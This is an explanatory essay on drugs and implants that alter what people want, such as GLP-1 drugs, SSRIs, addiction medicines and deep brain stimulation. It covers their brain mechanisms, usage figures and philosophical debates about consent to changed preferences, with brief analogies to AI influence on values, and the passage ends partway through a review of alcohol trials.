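# Drugs and implants that change what people want, as evidence for governing chosen preferences and AI influence on values

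## Which treatments change what people want, and how many people use them

Desire-altering treatments are drugs and devices that change what a person wants, or how strongly, by design or as a side effect. They include SSRI antidepressants, several addiction medicines, electrodes implanted deep in the brain, and the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity, of which semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy) is the best known. Some are decades old, and tens of millions of people now use at least one.

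Suppose a woman starts weekly semaglutide injections to lose weight. At first she thinks about food for much of the day and looks forward to a glass of wine in the evening. Three months later she forgets lunch, and a bottle of wine has stood open for two weeks. She had asked for the change in her eating, but nobody had told her that she might also lose interest in wine. When her doctor asks, she says she is happy with the treatment. *Experts have found an unexpected way weight-loss drugs change your brain* (Manek, 2026) reports that many people on these drugs describe less interest in rich food and sometimes in other pleasures, including hobbies, company and sex, though researchers do not yet know how common the wider effect is.

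Consent to medical treatment normally assumes that the patient will judge the result by the same wants she had when she weighed the risks. Here the treatment changes those wants. When the woman consented, she enjoyed her wine and might have objected to losing it. She now tells the doctor she doesn't miss it, but that is itself an effect of the drug. This makes the case a problem of governance as well as of medicine. A rule based only on the earlier judgement would hold people to wants they were trying to escape, but one based only on the later judgement would allow any treatment strong enough to make patients content with it. A similar difficulty arises if long use of an AI system shifts a person's values, usually without a prescription or any clear moment of consent.

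### Desires, and desires about desires

A desire, as the term is used here, is a pull towards an object or activity that tends to move a person to act. A craving is a strong desire that comes back uninvited and is hard to set aside. People also have desires about their own desires, which philosophers call second-order desires, a term Harry Frankfurt popularized. For example, a drinker can want a drink and at the same time want not to want it. Someone who asks for medicine against a craving is usually acting on a second-order desire.

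Prospective endorsement is a person's approval of a changed desire before the change, and retrospective endorsement is their approval once they have the new desire. The woman on semaglutide endorsed eating less both before and after the change, but she endorsed drinking less only afterwards, and the dispute is about the drinking. Conversely, people sometimes ask for a change and then regret it.

How often such gaps occur depends partly on a treatment's selectivity, the extent to which it changes the targeted desire without changing others. A perfectly selective drug would have reduced the woman's interest in food without affecting her interest in wine. Emotional blunting, a general weakening of feeling or interest, is the opposite extreme.

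It also matters which part of desire a treatment changes. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting, the pull towards a reward, from liking, the pleasure of having it, and argues that partly separate brain processes produce them. In his best-known experiments, he and his colleagues destroyed almost all the dopamine in rats' reward systems. The rats no longer wanted food, and would have starved without tube feeding. But they still liked sugar solution when it was put into their mouths, licking their lips much as healthy rats do. A patient in a similar state might never think of wine and still enjoy a glass that somebody poured for her. She would have lost less than someone who no longer enjoyed wine at all, but asking how often they drink would not distinguish the two.

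### What the treatments do in the brain

GLP-1, or glucagon-like peptide-1, is a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. Neurons in the hindbrain also make it and release it in two regions at the centre of the reward system: the ventral tegmental area, whose cells supply dopamine, and the nucleus accumbens, which receives it. *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface*, a review by Gao, Décarie‐Spain and colleagues (2026), describes the GLP-1 from these neurons as a natural brake on food reward, because rodents eat more high-fat food when experimenters block the GLP-1 receptor in either region. GLP-1 drugs activate the same receptor but last far longer than the hormone. They also act on the pancreas, which helps control blood sugar, and on the hypothalamus and hindbrain, which regulate ordinary hunger.

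Some rodent tests bear on Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking. In one, an animal must press a lever more times for each successive piece of food. Animals give up sooner on GLP-1 drugs, which means they want the food less. In another, animals get brief access to a sweet or fatty solution, and they lick it less when on the drugs. Gao and colleagues take this to suggest that the taste has become less pleasant, which would mean the drugs also reduce liking. But the animals might lick less only because they want the solution less. In rodents, the drugs have also reduced intake of alcohol, cocaine, nicotine and some opioids, though apparently not all opioids.

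A mouse study that Elizabeth Godschall and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026 traced one way this can happen. The researchers edited the mice's genes so that their GLP-1 receptors resembled human ones, then tested orforglipron, a GLP-1 pill that US regulators have approved, and a related compound, danuglipron. Both are small molecules, unlike semaglutide, which is a much larger peptide. According to NIH's *Oral small-molecule GLP-1 drugs penetrate deep into the brain to suppress cravings* (2026), the drugs triggered activity in the central amygdala, a region associated with desire that lies deeper than scientists had thought GLP-1 drugs could directly reach. This activity reduced dopamine release in the reward circuit while the mice ate for pleasure.

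The treated mice ate less high-fat food but normal amounts of their standard diet, which a general loss of hunger doesn't easily explain. Manek describes two further experiments that tested whether the reward circuit was responsible. In one, the researchers switched the circuit off with lasers and saw the same drop in preference for fatty food. In the other, they removed the GLP-1 receptors from the region, and the drugs then had a much smaller effect on how much fatty food the mice ate.

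That is good evidence of a mechanism for the pills in mice. Semaglutide may work less directly. Gao and colleagues cite preliminary findings that it enters the brain less readily than an older drug of its class, and suggest that it may reduce dopamine cells' activity through brain regions that are easier to reach from the bloodstream. There is less evidence in people, but brain scans are consistent with the mouse findings. Manek reports that people taking semaglutide showed less activity in reward regions than people not taking it when they looked at pictures of high-calorie food. It is less certain whether the circuit also explains the loss of pleasure that some patients report. Neuroscience News' *GLP-1 Drugs Found to Directly Rewire Brain’s Reward System* makes that connection, but eating and dopamine release are closer to measures of wanting than of liking.

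SSRIs (selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors) act on a different chemical messenger, serotonin. Nerve cells release serotonin into the gap between them and then pump it back in. SSRIs block the pump, so more serotonin stays in the gap. This begins within hours, but mood usually takes weeks to lift. The extra serotonin therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and researchers still disagree about the rest. A depressed person who recovers on an SSRI may want food, company and work again, while other users report emotional blunting or a loss of interest in sex.

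Medicines for addiction work in different ways. Naltrexone blocks the opioid receptors, so heroin has little effect. It also makes alcohol less rewarding, because part of the pleasure of drinking comes from opioids that the brain releases. Methadone and buprenorphine activate the same receptors. They partly replace the drug, with a slower and steadier effect that holds off withdrawal and craving, but the patient remains physically dependent on an opioid. Disulfiram stops the body from breaking alcohol down completely, so a toxic by-product builds up and causes flushing, nausea and a pounding heart. It largely leaves the reward system's response to alcohol unchanged, so a man who takes his tablet in the morning may want a drink just as much that evening, but he knows what it will do to him. Taking the tablet is a form of self-binding, in which he arranges things so that his later self cannot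 easily act on the desire.

Deep brain stimulation is the only one of these treatments that requires surgery. A surgeon places thin electrodes in a small region of the brain and connects them under the skin to a pulse generator, usually in the chest. Clinicians can adjust the current or switch it off from outside the body. For Parkinson's disease, the usual target is the subthalamic nucleus, which helps control movement but also affects motivation and restraint, so a setting that relieves stiffness can make some patients impulsive and others indifferent. For severe obsessive-compulsive disorder, surgeons target circuits between the frontal lobes and the reward system to weaken the compulsions themselves. Researchers have not settled how the pulses work, but a common view is that they disrupt abnormal patterns of brain activity.

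### Aim, means or side effect

Changing what a patient wants can be the aim of a treatment, a means to another aim, or a side effect. Doctors prescribe naltrexone, methadone and buprenorphine in large part to weaken cravings, and surgeons implant electrodes in large part to weaken compulsions. GLP-1 drugs for obesity reduce the desire for food as a means to the weight loss the patient wants. In Parkinson's disease, changed desire is a side effect of treating movement problems. With SSRIs it can be part of the aim or a side effect, since renewed interest in life is part of recovery from depression and lost interest in sex is not. Disulfiram doesn't fit neatly into these categories, because it aims to change what people do and may leave the desire as it was.

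The sorting applies to uses of a drug rather than to the drug itself. KFF (2025), a health policy research organisation, asked Americans who had ever taken a GLP-1 drug why they took it. Thirty per cent said mainly to lose weight, 38% mainly to treat a chronic condition such as diabetes, and 32% both. For someone treating diabetes, a smaller appetite may be a by-product of controlling blood sugar, even though the drug acts on the same circuits as in someone taking it to lose weight. Trials are now testing these drugs for alcohol dependence, and if doctors come to prescribe them for that, a loss of interest in wine like the woman's will be the aim rather than a side effect. Whether a changed desire is the aim, the means or a side effect matters for consent, because patients generally discuss the aim of a treatment with their doctor, and often the means, but a shift in some unrelated desire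 may never come up.

### How many people use them

Gallup's published figures for GLP-1 use in the United States seem to contradict one another. *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High* (2026), based on a survey of 5,065 adults in May and June, puts current use for weight loss at 11%, up from 3% in 2024, and lifetime use at 15%, up nine points. An earlier Gallup release, *Obesity Rate Declining in U.S.* (Witters and James, 2025), described 12.4% of adults as "using" the drugs, up from 5.8% in early 2024. Read literally, the two releases imply that current use fell from 12.4% to 11%, although the later one reports a record high.

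*Injectable Weight Loss Drugs* (Witters and Maese) reported the original 2024 survey, in which 6% of adults had at some time used the injections to lose weight and 3% were currently doing so. The 5.8% is evidently the lifetime figure before rounding, so the 12.4% beside it must also be lifetime use, despite the wording. *GLP-1 Drug Use Triples In Two Years As American Obesity Rate Falls* (Scott, 2026) puts current use in 2025 at 8%. The company reweighted its data in September 2026, after Scott wrote, but its figures for 2024 and 2026 did not change. Current use for weight loss has therefore risen from 3% in 2024 to 8% in 2025 and 11% in 2026, and lifetime use from about 6% to 12% to 15%. Part of the rise may come from changes in the questions. In 2024 the interviewers asked about injections and named semaglutide and liraglutide; by 2026 they were asking about "weight loss medications" in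 general and had added tirzepatide, a newer drug.

KFF found in November 2025 that 12% of adults were taking a GLP-1 drug and 18% had ever taken one. These figures are higher than the polling company's for 2025 because they cover every medical purpose. Diabetes accounts for much of the difference: 26.5% of American adults with diagnosed diabetes used the injections in 2024, according to *GLP-1 Injectable Use Among Adults With Diagnosed Diabetes* (Vahratian and Warren, 2025). In KFF's poll, about 11% of adults had ever taken the drugs at least partly to lose weight. That is close to the 12.4% above and to the research institute RAND's figure of nearly 12%, reported in Medical Economics' *12% of Americans have tried GLP-1s* (2025).

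The newest numbers are harder to reconcile. KFF's *Public Opinion on Prescription Drugs and Their Prices* (2026) still put current use for all purposes at 12% in March, only one point above Gallup's 11% for weight loss alone. Use may have grown by June, and sampling error may explain part of the mismatch, since KFF's 2025 poll of 1,350 people had a margin of error of three points. Gallup also names Ozempic in its question, so some people who take it for diabetes may have answered yes. At least one American adult in ten now appears to take one of these drugs. Witters and Maese equated 6% of adults with 15.5 million people, so 11% would be a little under 30 million.

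Most of the accessible counts cover all antidepressants, not just SSRIs, which are the most commonly prescribed kind (MDLinx, *Are Americans too dependent on SSRIs?*). In England, 8.89 million patients had at least one antidepressant prescription in 2024/25, according to NHSBSA (2025), the health service's prescription-data body. *Nine million people prescribed antidepressants in England* (Watson, 2026) reports that the total passed nine million the next year. The monthly average in the year to June 2026 was 5.1 million, according to Pharmacy Magazine's *Antidepressant prescriptions on the increase in England, reveals latest NHSBSA figures* (2026). The monthly figure is lower partly because people start and stop. In the United States, about 11.4% of adults took medication for depression in 2023, according to official data reported by KVIA, a Texas television station.

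Far fewer people use addiction medicines and implants, and the figures are rougher. The US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health found that about a million people received medication for opioid addiction in 2022. Surgeons around the world have implanted deep brain electrodes in well over 100,000 people since the late 1980s, mostly for movement disorders.

| Treatment | Place of changed desire | Number of users | Year and country |
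|---|---|---|---|
| GLP-1 drugs for weight loss | Means | 11% of adults now, 15% ever (Gallup) | 2026, US |
| GLP-1 drugs for any purpose | Means or side effect | 12% of adults now, 18% ever (KFF) | 2025, US |
| Antidepressants, including SSRIs | Partly aim, partly side effect | 8.89 million patients in the year (NHSBSA) | 2024/25, England |
| Medication for depression, including SSRIs | Partly aim, partly side effect | 11.4% of adults (KVIA) | 2023, US |
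| Medication for opioid addiction | Aim | About 1 million people in the year | 2022, US |
| Deep brain stimulation | Mostly side effect | Well over 100,000 people in total | Since the late 1980s, worldwide |

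## Philosophical arguments about which desires count when desires change

The woman on semaglutide might have objected beforehand to losing her taste for wine, but afterwards she did not mind. Philosophers disagree about which of these attitudes should count. Some judge by how a person's desires fit together at a single moment, and others by where the desires came from. A third group treats the earlier and later selves almost as two people with a stake in the same decision.

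### Frankfurt's addicts and the endorsement test

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) imagined three drug addicts who have the same physical addiction and always give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his craving. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to renew it if it began to fade. The third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, follows whichever desire is strongest and doesn't care which that is.

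For Frankfurt, a person's will is the desire that moves them to act, and a second-order volition is a wish that a particular desire be the one that does so. Someone can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition, like Frankfurt's doctor, who wants to feel a craving for narcotics to understand his patients but has no wish to act on it. The unwilling addict does have a second-order volition, but the desire that moves him is not the one he wants to be moved by, which is why he can say that he takes the drug against his will. The willing addict's will is not free either, since the craving would move him whatever he thought of it. Yet Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for taking it, because he has made the craving his own. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, explains that the pair became famous because neither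 man controls what he does, so if we judge them differently, it must be because only one of them expresses himself in doing it.

Frankfurt's account of freedom and responsibility also supplies a test for desire-altering treatment. A treatment helps when it leads a person to act on the desire they want to act on. Naltrexone passes this test for the unwilling addict if it weakens his craving enough that he acts on his wish to refrain. The same drug would fail for the willing addict. Disulfiram also passes, even though the patient still fights the craving every evening, at least if his wish to stay sober holds him back and not just his fear of vomiting.

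Frankfurt's test is less useful for the woman's desire for wine. Before treatment she was content to want her evening glass, and three months later she is content not to want it. The test compares desires held at the same time, and hers agree with each other on both dates, so it gives no reason to favor either set of desires over the other.

### Where does the endorsement get its authority?

Gary Watson raised the regress objection in *Free Agency* (1975). Second-order volitions are themselves desires, so adding them to a conflict only adds more competing desires. Someone could be a wanton about his second-order desires, indifferent to which of them prevails. If a third-order desire has to settle the matter, a fourth-order desire is needed to support the third, and so on without end.

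Frankfurt anticipated the objection that each higher-order desire might need a still higher one to endorse it. He answered that a person can commit himself decisively to a desire. A man who wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work has no need to ask whether he wants to want that. Watson replied that simply refusing to consider further levels of desire is arbitrary. He added that if commitment is what counts, a person can commit himself directly to a course of action, which makes higher-order desires secondary.

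Watson preferred to distinguish what moves a person from what the person values, meaning the aims and principles they would describe, in a calm and honest moment, as part of a good life. This distinction matters for weight-loss drugs because a wish to lose one's appetite may not express one's values. Watson observed that people can be as estranged from their upbringing as from their appetites. Someone may recoil from divorce, for example, while seeing no reason to stay married. Suppose a man asks for semaglutide because his family shamed him about his weight, though on reflection he sees nothing wrong with his weight. He has a second-order desire to eat less, so he might pass Frankfurt's test, but he doesn't value what he is asking for. Freeman and Emerick warn in *Ozempic, Coerced Weight-Loss, and Threats to Rationality* that outside pressure can have a similar effect.

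Watson's test depends on what a person judges in a cool moment. He noted that a strong desire, or a drug, can colour judgement for as long as it lasts, so that people praise a thing only while they want it. It is easy to tell when the influence of a night's drinking has passed. With a weekly injection taken for years, it is unclear which state is the cool one, because the woman judges wine either while craving it or while under the influence of the drug.

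A treatment could also produce the patient's endorsement of the change. An implant might remove his interest in wine and, through a second electrode, make him approve of the loss. In a footnote, Frankfurt considered a similar case, in which another person has deliberately made the willing addict what he is. He wrote that both may then be fully responsible for the drug-taking, as two people may each be fully responsible for a light that both switched on. This settles who is to blame for what the addict does now, but not whether the other person was entitled to change him. The addict's approval can hardly settle that either, since it is part of what was done to him.

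John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) proposes a historical condition under which a desire is autonomous only if the person did not resist its development, or would not have resisted it had they attended to the process. A desire produced by the implant fails this condition if the patient would have objected while it was developing. The wine case is less clear. If someone had told the woman in the second week that she was losing her pleasure in an evening glass, she might have stopped the injections, or she might not have minded.

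### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster used the story as his model for adaptive preferences. People often stop wanting what they cannot have, through a process they neither choose nor notice. Elster used this to criticize utilitarianism, which judges a society by how far it satisfies people's wants. If people want little because they have adapted to poverty, their contentment is weak evidence that the society treats them well.

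An SSRI can cause a patient to lose interest in sex. If his doctor tells him that nothing can be done, he may decide a year later that sex was never very important to him. His satisfaction score would then recover whether or not he had lost something of value.

Elster distinguished this from character planning, in which people deliberately reshape their own desires, as the Stoics tried to do. Someone who asks for naltrexone is using a drug to reshape his desires. The woman's loss of interest in wine fits neither description. She didn't plan it, but she wasn't adapting to a shortage either, because she had an open bottle in her kitchen. Elster's mechanism doesn't explain her contentment, but his warning still applies to it, because the process she is judging also shaped her judgement.

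Elster suggested testing a preference by changing the options. A preference based on experience of both alternatives should survive the change, whereas "sour grapes", the dislike of something because it is out of reach, tends to disappear once the thing is available. The nearest equivalent for a drug that reduces craving for wine is for the person to stop taking it and then say which condition she prefers, having known both. A returning craving proves little, because it may only mean that the drug had been working. Her answer would not be neutral, because the craving may be influencing her again, but if she praises the treated state while craving wine, the drug cannot be what makes her say so.

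### Earlier and later selves

The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) went further in *Later Selves and Moral Principles*, questioning how deeply a life is unified. He held that being the same person over time consists in connections of memory, intention and character, which can be strong or weak. He compared a life to the history of a nation, whose successive stages may have more or less in common.

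Parfit's best-known example is a young Russian nobleman who will one day inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he expects his ideals to fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks her to, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thought that the wife could reasonably feel bound to the young man, and feel that the older one has no power to release her from her promise.

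Suppose a composer starts an SSRI for depression. She makes her husband promise that if she stops caring about music, he will get her off the tablets, whatever she says by then. Six months later she is sleeping well and enjoying her children but has written no music, and she asks him to drop the subject. Her case is only partly like the Russian's. She has kept nearly all her memories, attachments and projects, so by Parfit's measure she is much the same person and can release her husband from his promise. She was also ill when she asked for the promise, and the Russian was not. Doctors in the Netherlands faced a harder version of this problem with a patient whose brain stimulator changed his state of mind when it was on.

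How long the earlier self binds the later one also matters. An injection of long-acting naltrexone blocks opioids for about a month, and the patient can then decline the next one, whereas the nobleman meant to bind himself for life.

L. A. Paul, an American philosopher, asked in *Transformative Experience* (2014) how anyone can choose such a change rationally. She called an experience epistemically transformative if nobody can know what it is like without having it, and personally transformative if it changes what one cares about most. Becoming a parent is usually both. Her most famous example is becoming a vampire. All your friends who have done it say that it is wonderful, but they are vampires now, and you can't tell whether you would be glad or only changed into somebody who is glad. Paul argued that you can't choose by comparing how good the two lives would be for you if you cannot imagine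 one of them and would judge it by values you don't yet have. She suggested choosing instead by whether you want to discover who you would become.

Someone who has thought about food all day since childhood may be equally unable to imagine not doing so. In most other ways, choosing a GLP-1 drug is easier than choosing parenthood. Many people have taken the drugs, and some have stopped and can compare life on and off them. A patient can also try one for a few months. Only a minority would find their deepest values altered by a smaller appetite. Paul's problem becomes more serious as the side effects spread beyond food, or when stopping doesn't restore the earlier state.

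Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied the point to policy in 2019. Defenders of nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything, hold that a nudge is legitimate if the people it steers approve of it by their own standards. Paul and Sunstein object, in Pettigrew's summary, that when a nudge leads to a transformative experience, people may approve afterwards only because the experience changed their values. A clinic that justified a treatment by its patients' satisfaction would face the same objection.

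### Pettigrew's weighted average, worked through

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), offers a way to decide that doesn't hand the choice to any single self. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a short essay on the book, he explains that it grew out of his own long uncertainty about adopting a child. He came to treat himself as a kind of corporation, made up of selves with different values. To evaluate an option, he takes the utility that each past, present and future self assigns to it, meaning how good it is by that self's values, and forms a weighted average:

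value of an option = (past weight × past utility) + (present weight × present utility) + (future weight × future utility)

The weights add up to one. Where the outcome is uncertain, the person uses the probabilities they believe now.

Suppose a man of fifty is considering a drug that would quiet his craving for alcohol and probably end his interest in wine as well. In his thirties he built a wine cellar and made a circle of friends through wine. At that age he would have rated taking the drug at 2 out of 10 and refusing it at 8. Today he rates taking it at 5 and refusing it at 6. If he takes it, he will be calm and healthy and will rate the result at 9. If he refuses, he will drink more than he would like and will rate that at 4.

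| Weights: past, present, future | Value of taking the drug | Value of refusing | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | Refuse |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 5.3 | 6.0 | Refuse |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 6.0 | 5.6 | Take |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 7.0 | 5.0 | Take |

The man's ratings are the same in every row, so his decision depends only on the weights. If his past self gets no weight, he should take the drug when his future self gets more than a sixth of the total, but if his past self gets a fifth, his future self needs more than a third. Pettigrew argues about how to set the weights, and Parfit's connections offer one natural guide, since a self who shares more of your character might have a stronger claim on your choices. But two men could both use the formula correctly and reach opposite decisions if one cares about staying true to his younger self and the other thinks only of the years ahead.

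The two selves' ratings also have to share a scale. Suppose the future self gives higher ratings for the same strength of feeling, so that its 9 and 4 correspond to 4.5 and 2 in the present self's units. With the weights in the third row, taking the drug then scores 4.2 and refusing scores 4.8, which reverses the result. No instrument exists for comparing how strongly two selves feel, although a person who remembers one state while living in the other may be able to compare them roughly.

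The choice also depends on how probable each outcome is. Suppose the drug might cause emotional blunting, and that the past, present and future selves would rate that outcome at 0, 1 and 3. Under the weights in the third row, blunting is worth 1.6, compared with 6.0 if all goes well and 5.6 if the man refuses the drug. He should refuse if he thinks the chance of blunting is greater than about 9%. He could estimate that chance from clinical trials.

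Averaging does not by itself solve the problem of manufactured approval, which also arises in formal models of AI systems that can change their users' preferences. If a drug made people rate any life at 10, the future self's 10 would raise the value of taking it, however poor the life was. Some philosophers defend a stricter view, that we have reason to satisfy the preferences people have but no reason to create new preferences just to satisfy them. That would prevent the future self's approval from overriding the present self's preferences, but it would also disregard the gratitude of a severely depressed patient who saw no point in treatment until it worked. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, remarks that philosophers have discussed changing preferences at length in theories of rational choice but hardly at all in theories of autonomy. Most of the argument about actual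 drugs, however, has been about autonomy.

### Prozac and the true self

The American psychiatrist Peter Kramer started the modern version of that argument with *Listening to Prozac* (1993). His patient Tess had spent her life looking after other people and had been depressed for years. On Prozac, an SSRI, she recovered and also became confident and sociable for the first time. Some months after coming off it, she felt herself slipping and told Kramer that she was not herself. This puzzled him because she had been anxious for most of her life, and if she was right, a drug had shown her who she was.

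The philosopher David DeGrazia defended using drugs to change one's personality in *Prozac, Enhancement, and Self-Creation* (2000). He imagined a woman who isn't ill but wants to be more outgoing and decisive, and who asks for Prozac because it is quicker and cheaper than therapy. The objection that the new personality isn't really hers assumes that she already has a fixed self to be true to. DeGrazia thought that people partly create themselves, and that the result is authentic if the project comes from their own values and they are honest about it. This is close to Frankfurt's endorsement test and has the same difficulty about where the values came from.

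The bioethicist Carl Elliott worried less about false selves than about the feelings the drug might suppress. In essays from the same period, he described an accountant in suburban Illinois who looks at his house and his lawnmower and wonders whether this is all there is. Elliott called the man's condition alienation, a sense of not fitting one's life, and thought it could be an accurate response to that life. An antidepressant might make the man feel better without changing his life.

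DeGrazia and Elliott are partly talking about different patients. Treatment seems to have helped Tess change her life, whereas the accountant might change nothing. Elliott's objection is therefore strongest when a feeling carries information that the person could act on. It is much weaker when the treatment is for a heroin craving, or for a depression so heavy that the patient can't act on anything. On Elliott's view, a doctor should find out what an unwanted feeling is about before removing it.

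### Ozempic, autonomy and temperance

The GLP-1 drugs reopened the dispute, this time over appetite rather than mood. Ryan and Savulescu (2025), in *The Ethics of Ozempic and Wegovy*, argue that semaglutide can make people more autonomous. They compare it with disulfiram and with stomach surgery, which makes people feel full or sick if they eat too much. With either of those treatments, the desire may continue to occupy the patient's attention. They write that semaglutide "frees a person from the problematic desire" and so, in a way, lets people choose their own desires. They also note that a patient can stop taking it, while some stomach operations are permanent.

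Ryan and Savulescu reject the criticism that semaglutide is an easy way out, because users must keep up the injections, usually diet and exercise as well, and accept side effects and the hostility that fat people often meet in clinics. That is a fair answer to the charge of laziness, but their case for autonomy is less complete because it assumes the drug removes only the unwanted desire. They list anhedonia, a loss of pleasure, among the rare side effects, but do not ask how it would affect the claim that patients choose their desires. They had little evidence to go on, since they knew of no formal studies of what taking the drug is like beyond the side effects recorded in trials.

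Räsänen and Ahola-Launonen (2025), in *Weighty matters*, criticize the idea of autonomy itself as too individualistic. They argue that stigma, discrimination and economic inequality shape the decision to take semaglutide, and that treating a socially produced problem with medicine makes reform of food markets and environments seem less urgent. Ryan (2025), in *Reply*, accepts that the original paper needed a broader conception of autonomy and more about race, class and gender, but she cautions that critics of unjust structures can end up denying the agency of the people they want to defend. Both sides have a point in the case of the man whose family shamed him. His wish for the drug may come from stigma, which is a reason to talk it over with him, but not to assume that every fat patient who asks for semaglutide is a victim of stigma who doesn't know their own mind.

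Other critics object to how the drug changes desires. Tooming argues in *The risks of erasing our desire with Ozempic* that a desire is part of how a person sees and values the world, so it is a mistake to treat it as an alien force, though he concedes that a craving can feel like one to someone struggling with their weight. He would have people reshape their cravings through imagination. Law & Liberty's *Ozempic* draws on Augustine to make a similar religious argument that we should examine desires to learn what they are really for, since a person who keeps wanting food may be lonely. Medeiros (2025) argues in *Ozempic is the First Posthuman Drug* that such drugs deprive people of chances for self-development and of the well-being that comes with achievement.

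These arguments assume that people would otherwise examine their desires and that doing so would work. If someone's constant hunger is largely biological, self-examination may reveal little. A reader who took Ozempic for diabetes commented on Tooming's essay that his desires were as strong as ever but he needed less to satisfy them, such as a glass of wine instead of half a bottle. If his experience is common, many users don't experience the loss the critics describe.

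Aristotle distinguished continence, in which a person feels a bad desire and resists it, from temperance, in which the desire doesn't arise or arises only in the right measure. He ranked temperance higher. *The Ozempic Era Should Change How We Think About Self-Control*, an essay about drugs like Ozempic, points out that they bring people closer to temperance, because they make the temptation fade rather than making anyone better at resisting it. The essay adds that thin people may have been getting credit for resisting temptations they never felt.

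It is less clear that a drug can supply the virtue of temperance itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle*, Aristotle held that a virtue is an active condition in which a person chooses an action knowingly and for its own sake. Someone who eats less because they forgot lunch hasn't made such a choice. Aristotle also recognised an opposite fault, insensibility, in people who take too little pleasure in food, drink and sex. A patient who eats moderately and enjoys it looks temperate, while one who no longer cares what they eat looks insensible, though both may lose the same amount of weight. The difference is between wanting food less and liking it less. Jordan, in *The Obesity Market*, sees the drug as an opportunity to practise temperance, which seems the most defensible version of the claim. On this view, the injection reduces appetite, and the patient still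 decides which habits to form.

In *Suppressing appetites, doping virtue?* (*Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2026), Ed Jesudason, a professor who also works in Scotland's health service, considers what would happen to society if drug makers tuned the successors of GLP-1 drugs to produce general temperance, and even docility. In *Appetite apocalypse*, he compares this with social media algorithms, which already tailor their influence to each user. He grants that crime linked to drink and gambling might fall. But he argues that free people are entitled to some mistaken choices, and that a population that had lost its unhealthy appetites might also lose its appetite for justice, which would suit an authoritarian government.

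The forecast assumes that a drug that reduces interest in wine also reduces interest in politics, which nobody has shown. But Jesudason does identify a risk that tests of individual endorsement would miss. Each citizen might approve of becoming a little calmer, both before and after the change, and the country could still end up with too few people willing to make trouble.

### What a policy must decide and what it must find out

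Philosophers have not identified a moment at which a person's judgement of their own changed desires is final, and more data would not help them find one. Anyone who writes rules for these treatments therefore has to choose whether to require approval before the treatment, during it, or after a pause long enough for the effect to wear off, and decide what happens when a person's answers conflict. They must also decide whether consent to losing one desire covers others that fade with it, how long people may bind their later selves, and what disqualifies an approval, for example pressure, ignorance of a likely effect, or the treatment's own influence on the person approving.

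Other questions are factual, such as how often the drugs weaken desires they weren't meant to weaken, and whether they reduce pleasure or only the desire for it. Another is whether people who have stopped taking the drugs still say that they preferred the treated state. If they do, there is much less reason to suspect that the drug produced their approval. The man with the cellar needs answers to both kinds of question. His weights and ratings put the highest acceptable risk of blunting at 9%, a figure he couldn't have got from any trial, but he can learn whether the real risk is 2% or 20% only from evidence about other patients.

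## What controlled trials show about how selectively drugs change wanting

A person can agree to lose one craving only if the treatment leaves most of their other desires alone. Randomised trials are the obvious way to find out whether a drug's risk of emotional blunting is below the 9% that the man with the wine cellar would accept. People who volunteer for alcohol treatment usually drink less even when the injection is a placebo, and a placebo group lets researchers subtract that effect.

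To tell how selectively a drug changes wanting, researchers have to measure at least the desire it targets and one the patient would like to keep. They have studied alcohol craving in detail but have hardly studied the desires people want to keep.

### How researchers measure wanting

The simplest way to measure craving is to ask people about it. The Penn Alcohol Craving Scale has five questions about the past week, such as how often the person thought about drinking and how hard it was to resist, and gives a score from 0 to 30. It can only detect cravings that people notice and are willing to admit. In cue-reactivity tests, people lie in a brain scanner and look at pictures of drinks, or hold and smell their favourite drink and rate their craving at that moment.

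Other methods measure behaviour. In laboratory self-administration, researchers serve people alcohol and record how much they drink. To measure drinking outside the laboratory, most trials use the Timeline Followback, an interview in which people use a calendar to reconstruct what they drank each day. How much people drink depends on wanting, but also on liking, fullness, money, company and any effort to cut down.

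A drug that makes people stop one drink earlier can look very powerful on one measure taken from a drinking diary and useless on another. Suppose a woman has four drinks on each of four evenings a week, and on treatment she has three. Her weekly total falls by a quarter, from 16 drinks to 12, and her number of drinking days stays the same. But American researchers usually count four drinks in a day as heavy drinking for a woman, so her heavy drinking days fall from four a week to none.

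### The GLP-1 alcohol trials

*Exenatide once weekly for alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in Copenhagen that randomly assigned 127 patients to weekly injections of either placebo or the older GLP-1 drug exenatide for 26 weeks. Everyone also had cognitive behavioural therapy. Heavy drinking days fell sharply in both groups, with no significant difference between them, and 54% of the patients dropped out.

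Among the 33 patients whose brain scans were compared, those on exenatide ended with a weaker response to alcohol cues in the ventral striatum, a region central to reward. But the cravings they reported fell no more than the placebo group's, and the weaker brain response was not associated with less drinking. Exenatide may have reduced a kind of wanting that people cannot feel, or the scans may have detected something that has little to do with drinking. It is hard to tell from so few patients.

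Among the 30 patients with a body mass index (BMI) above 30, exenatide reduced heavy drinking days by 23.6 percentage points more than placebo. Among the 52 with a BMI below 25, heavy drinking days were 27.5 points higher on exenatide than on placebo. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and a reader who believes the benefit in the first group has reason to take the harm in the second seriously too. Gao and colleagues write in their review that exenatide reduced heavy drinking days, particularly in obese patients, but the trial found no such effect in the whole group.

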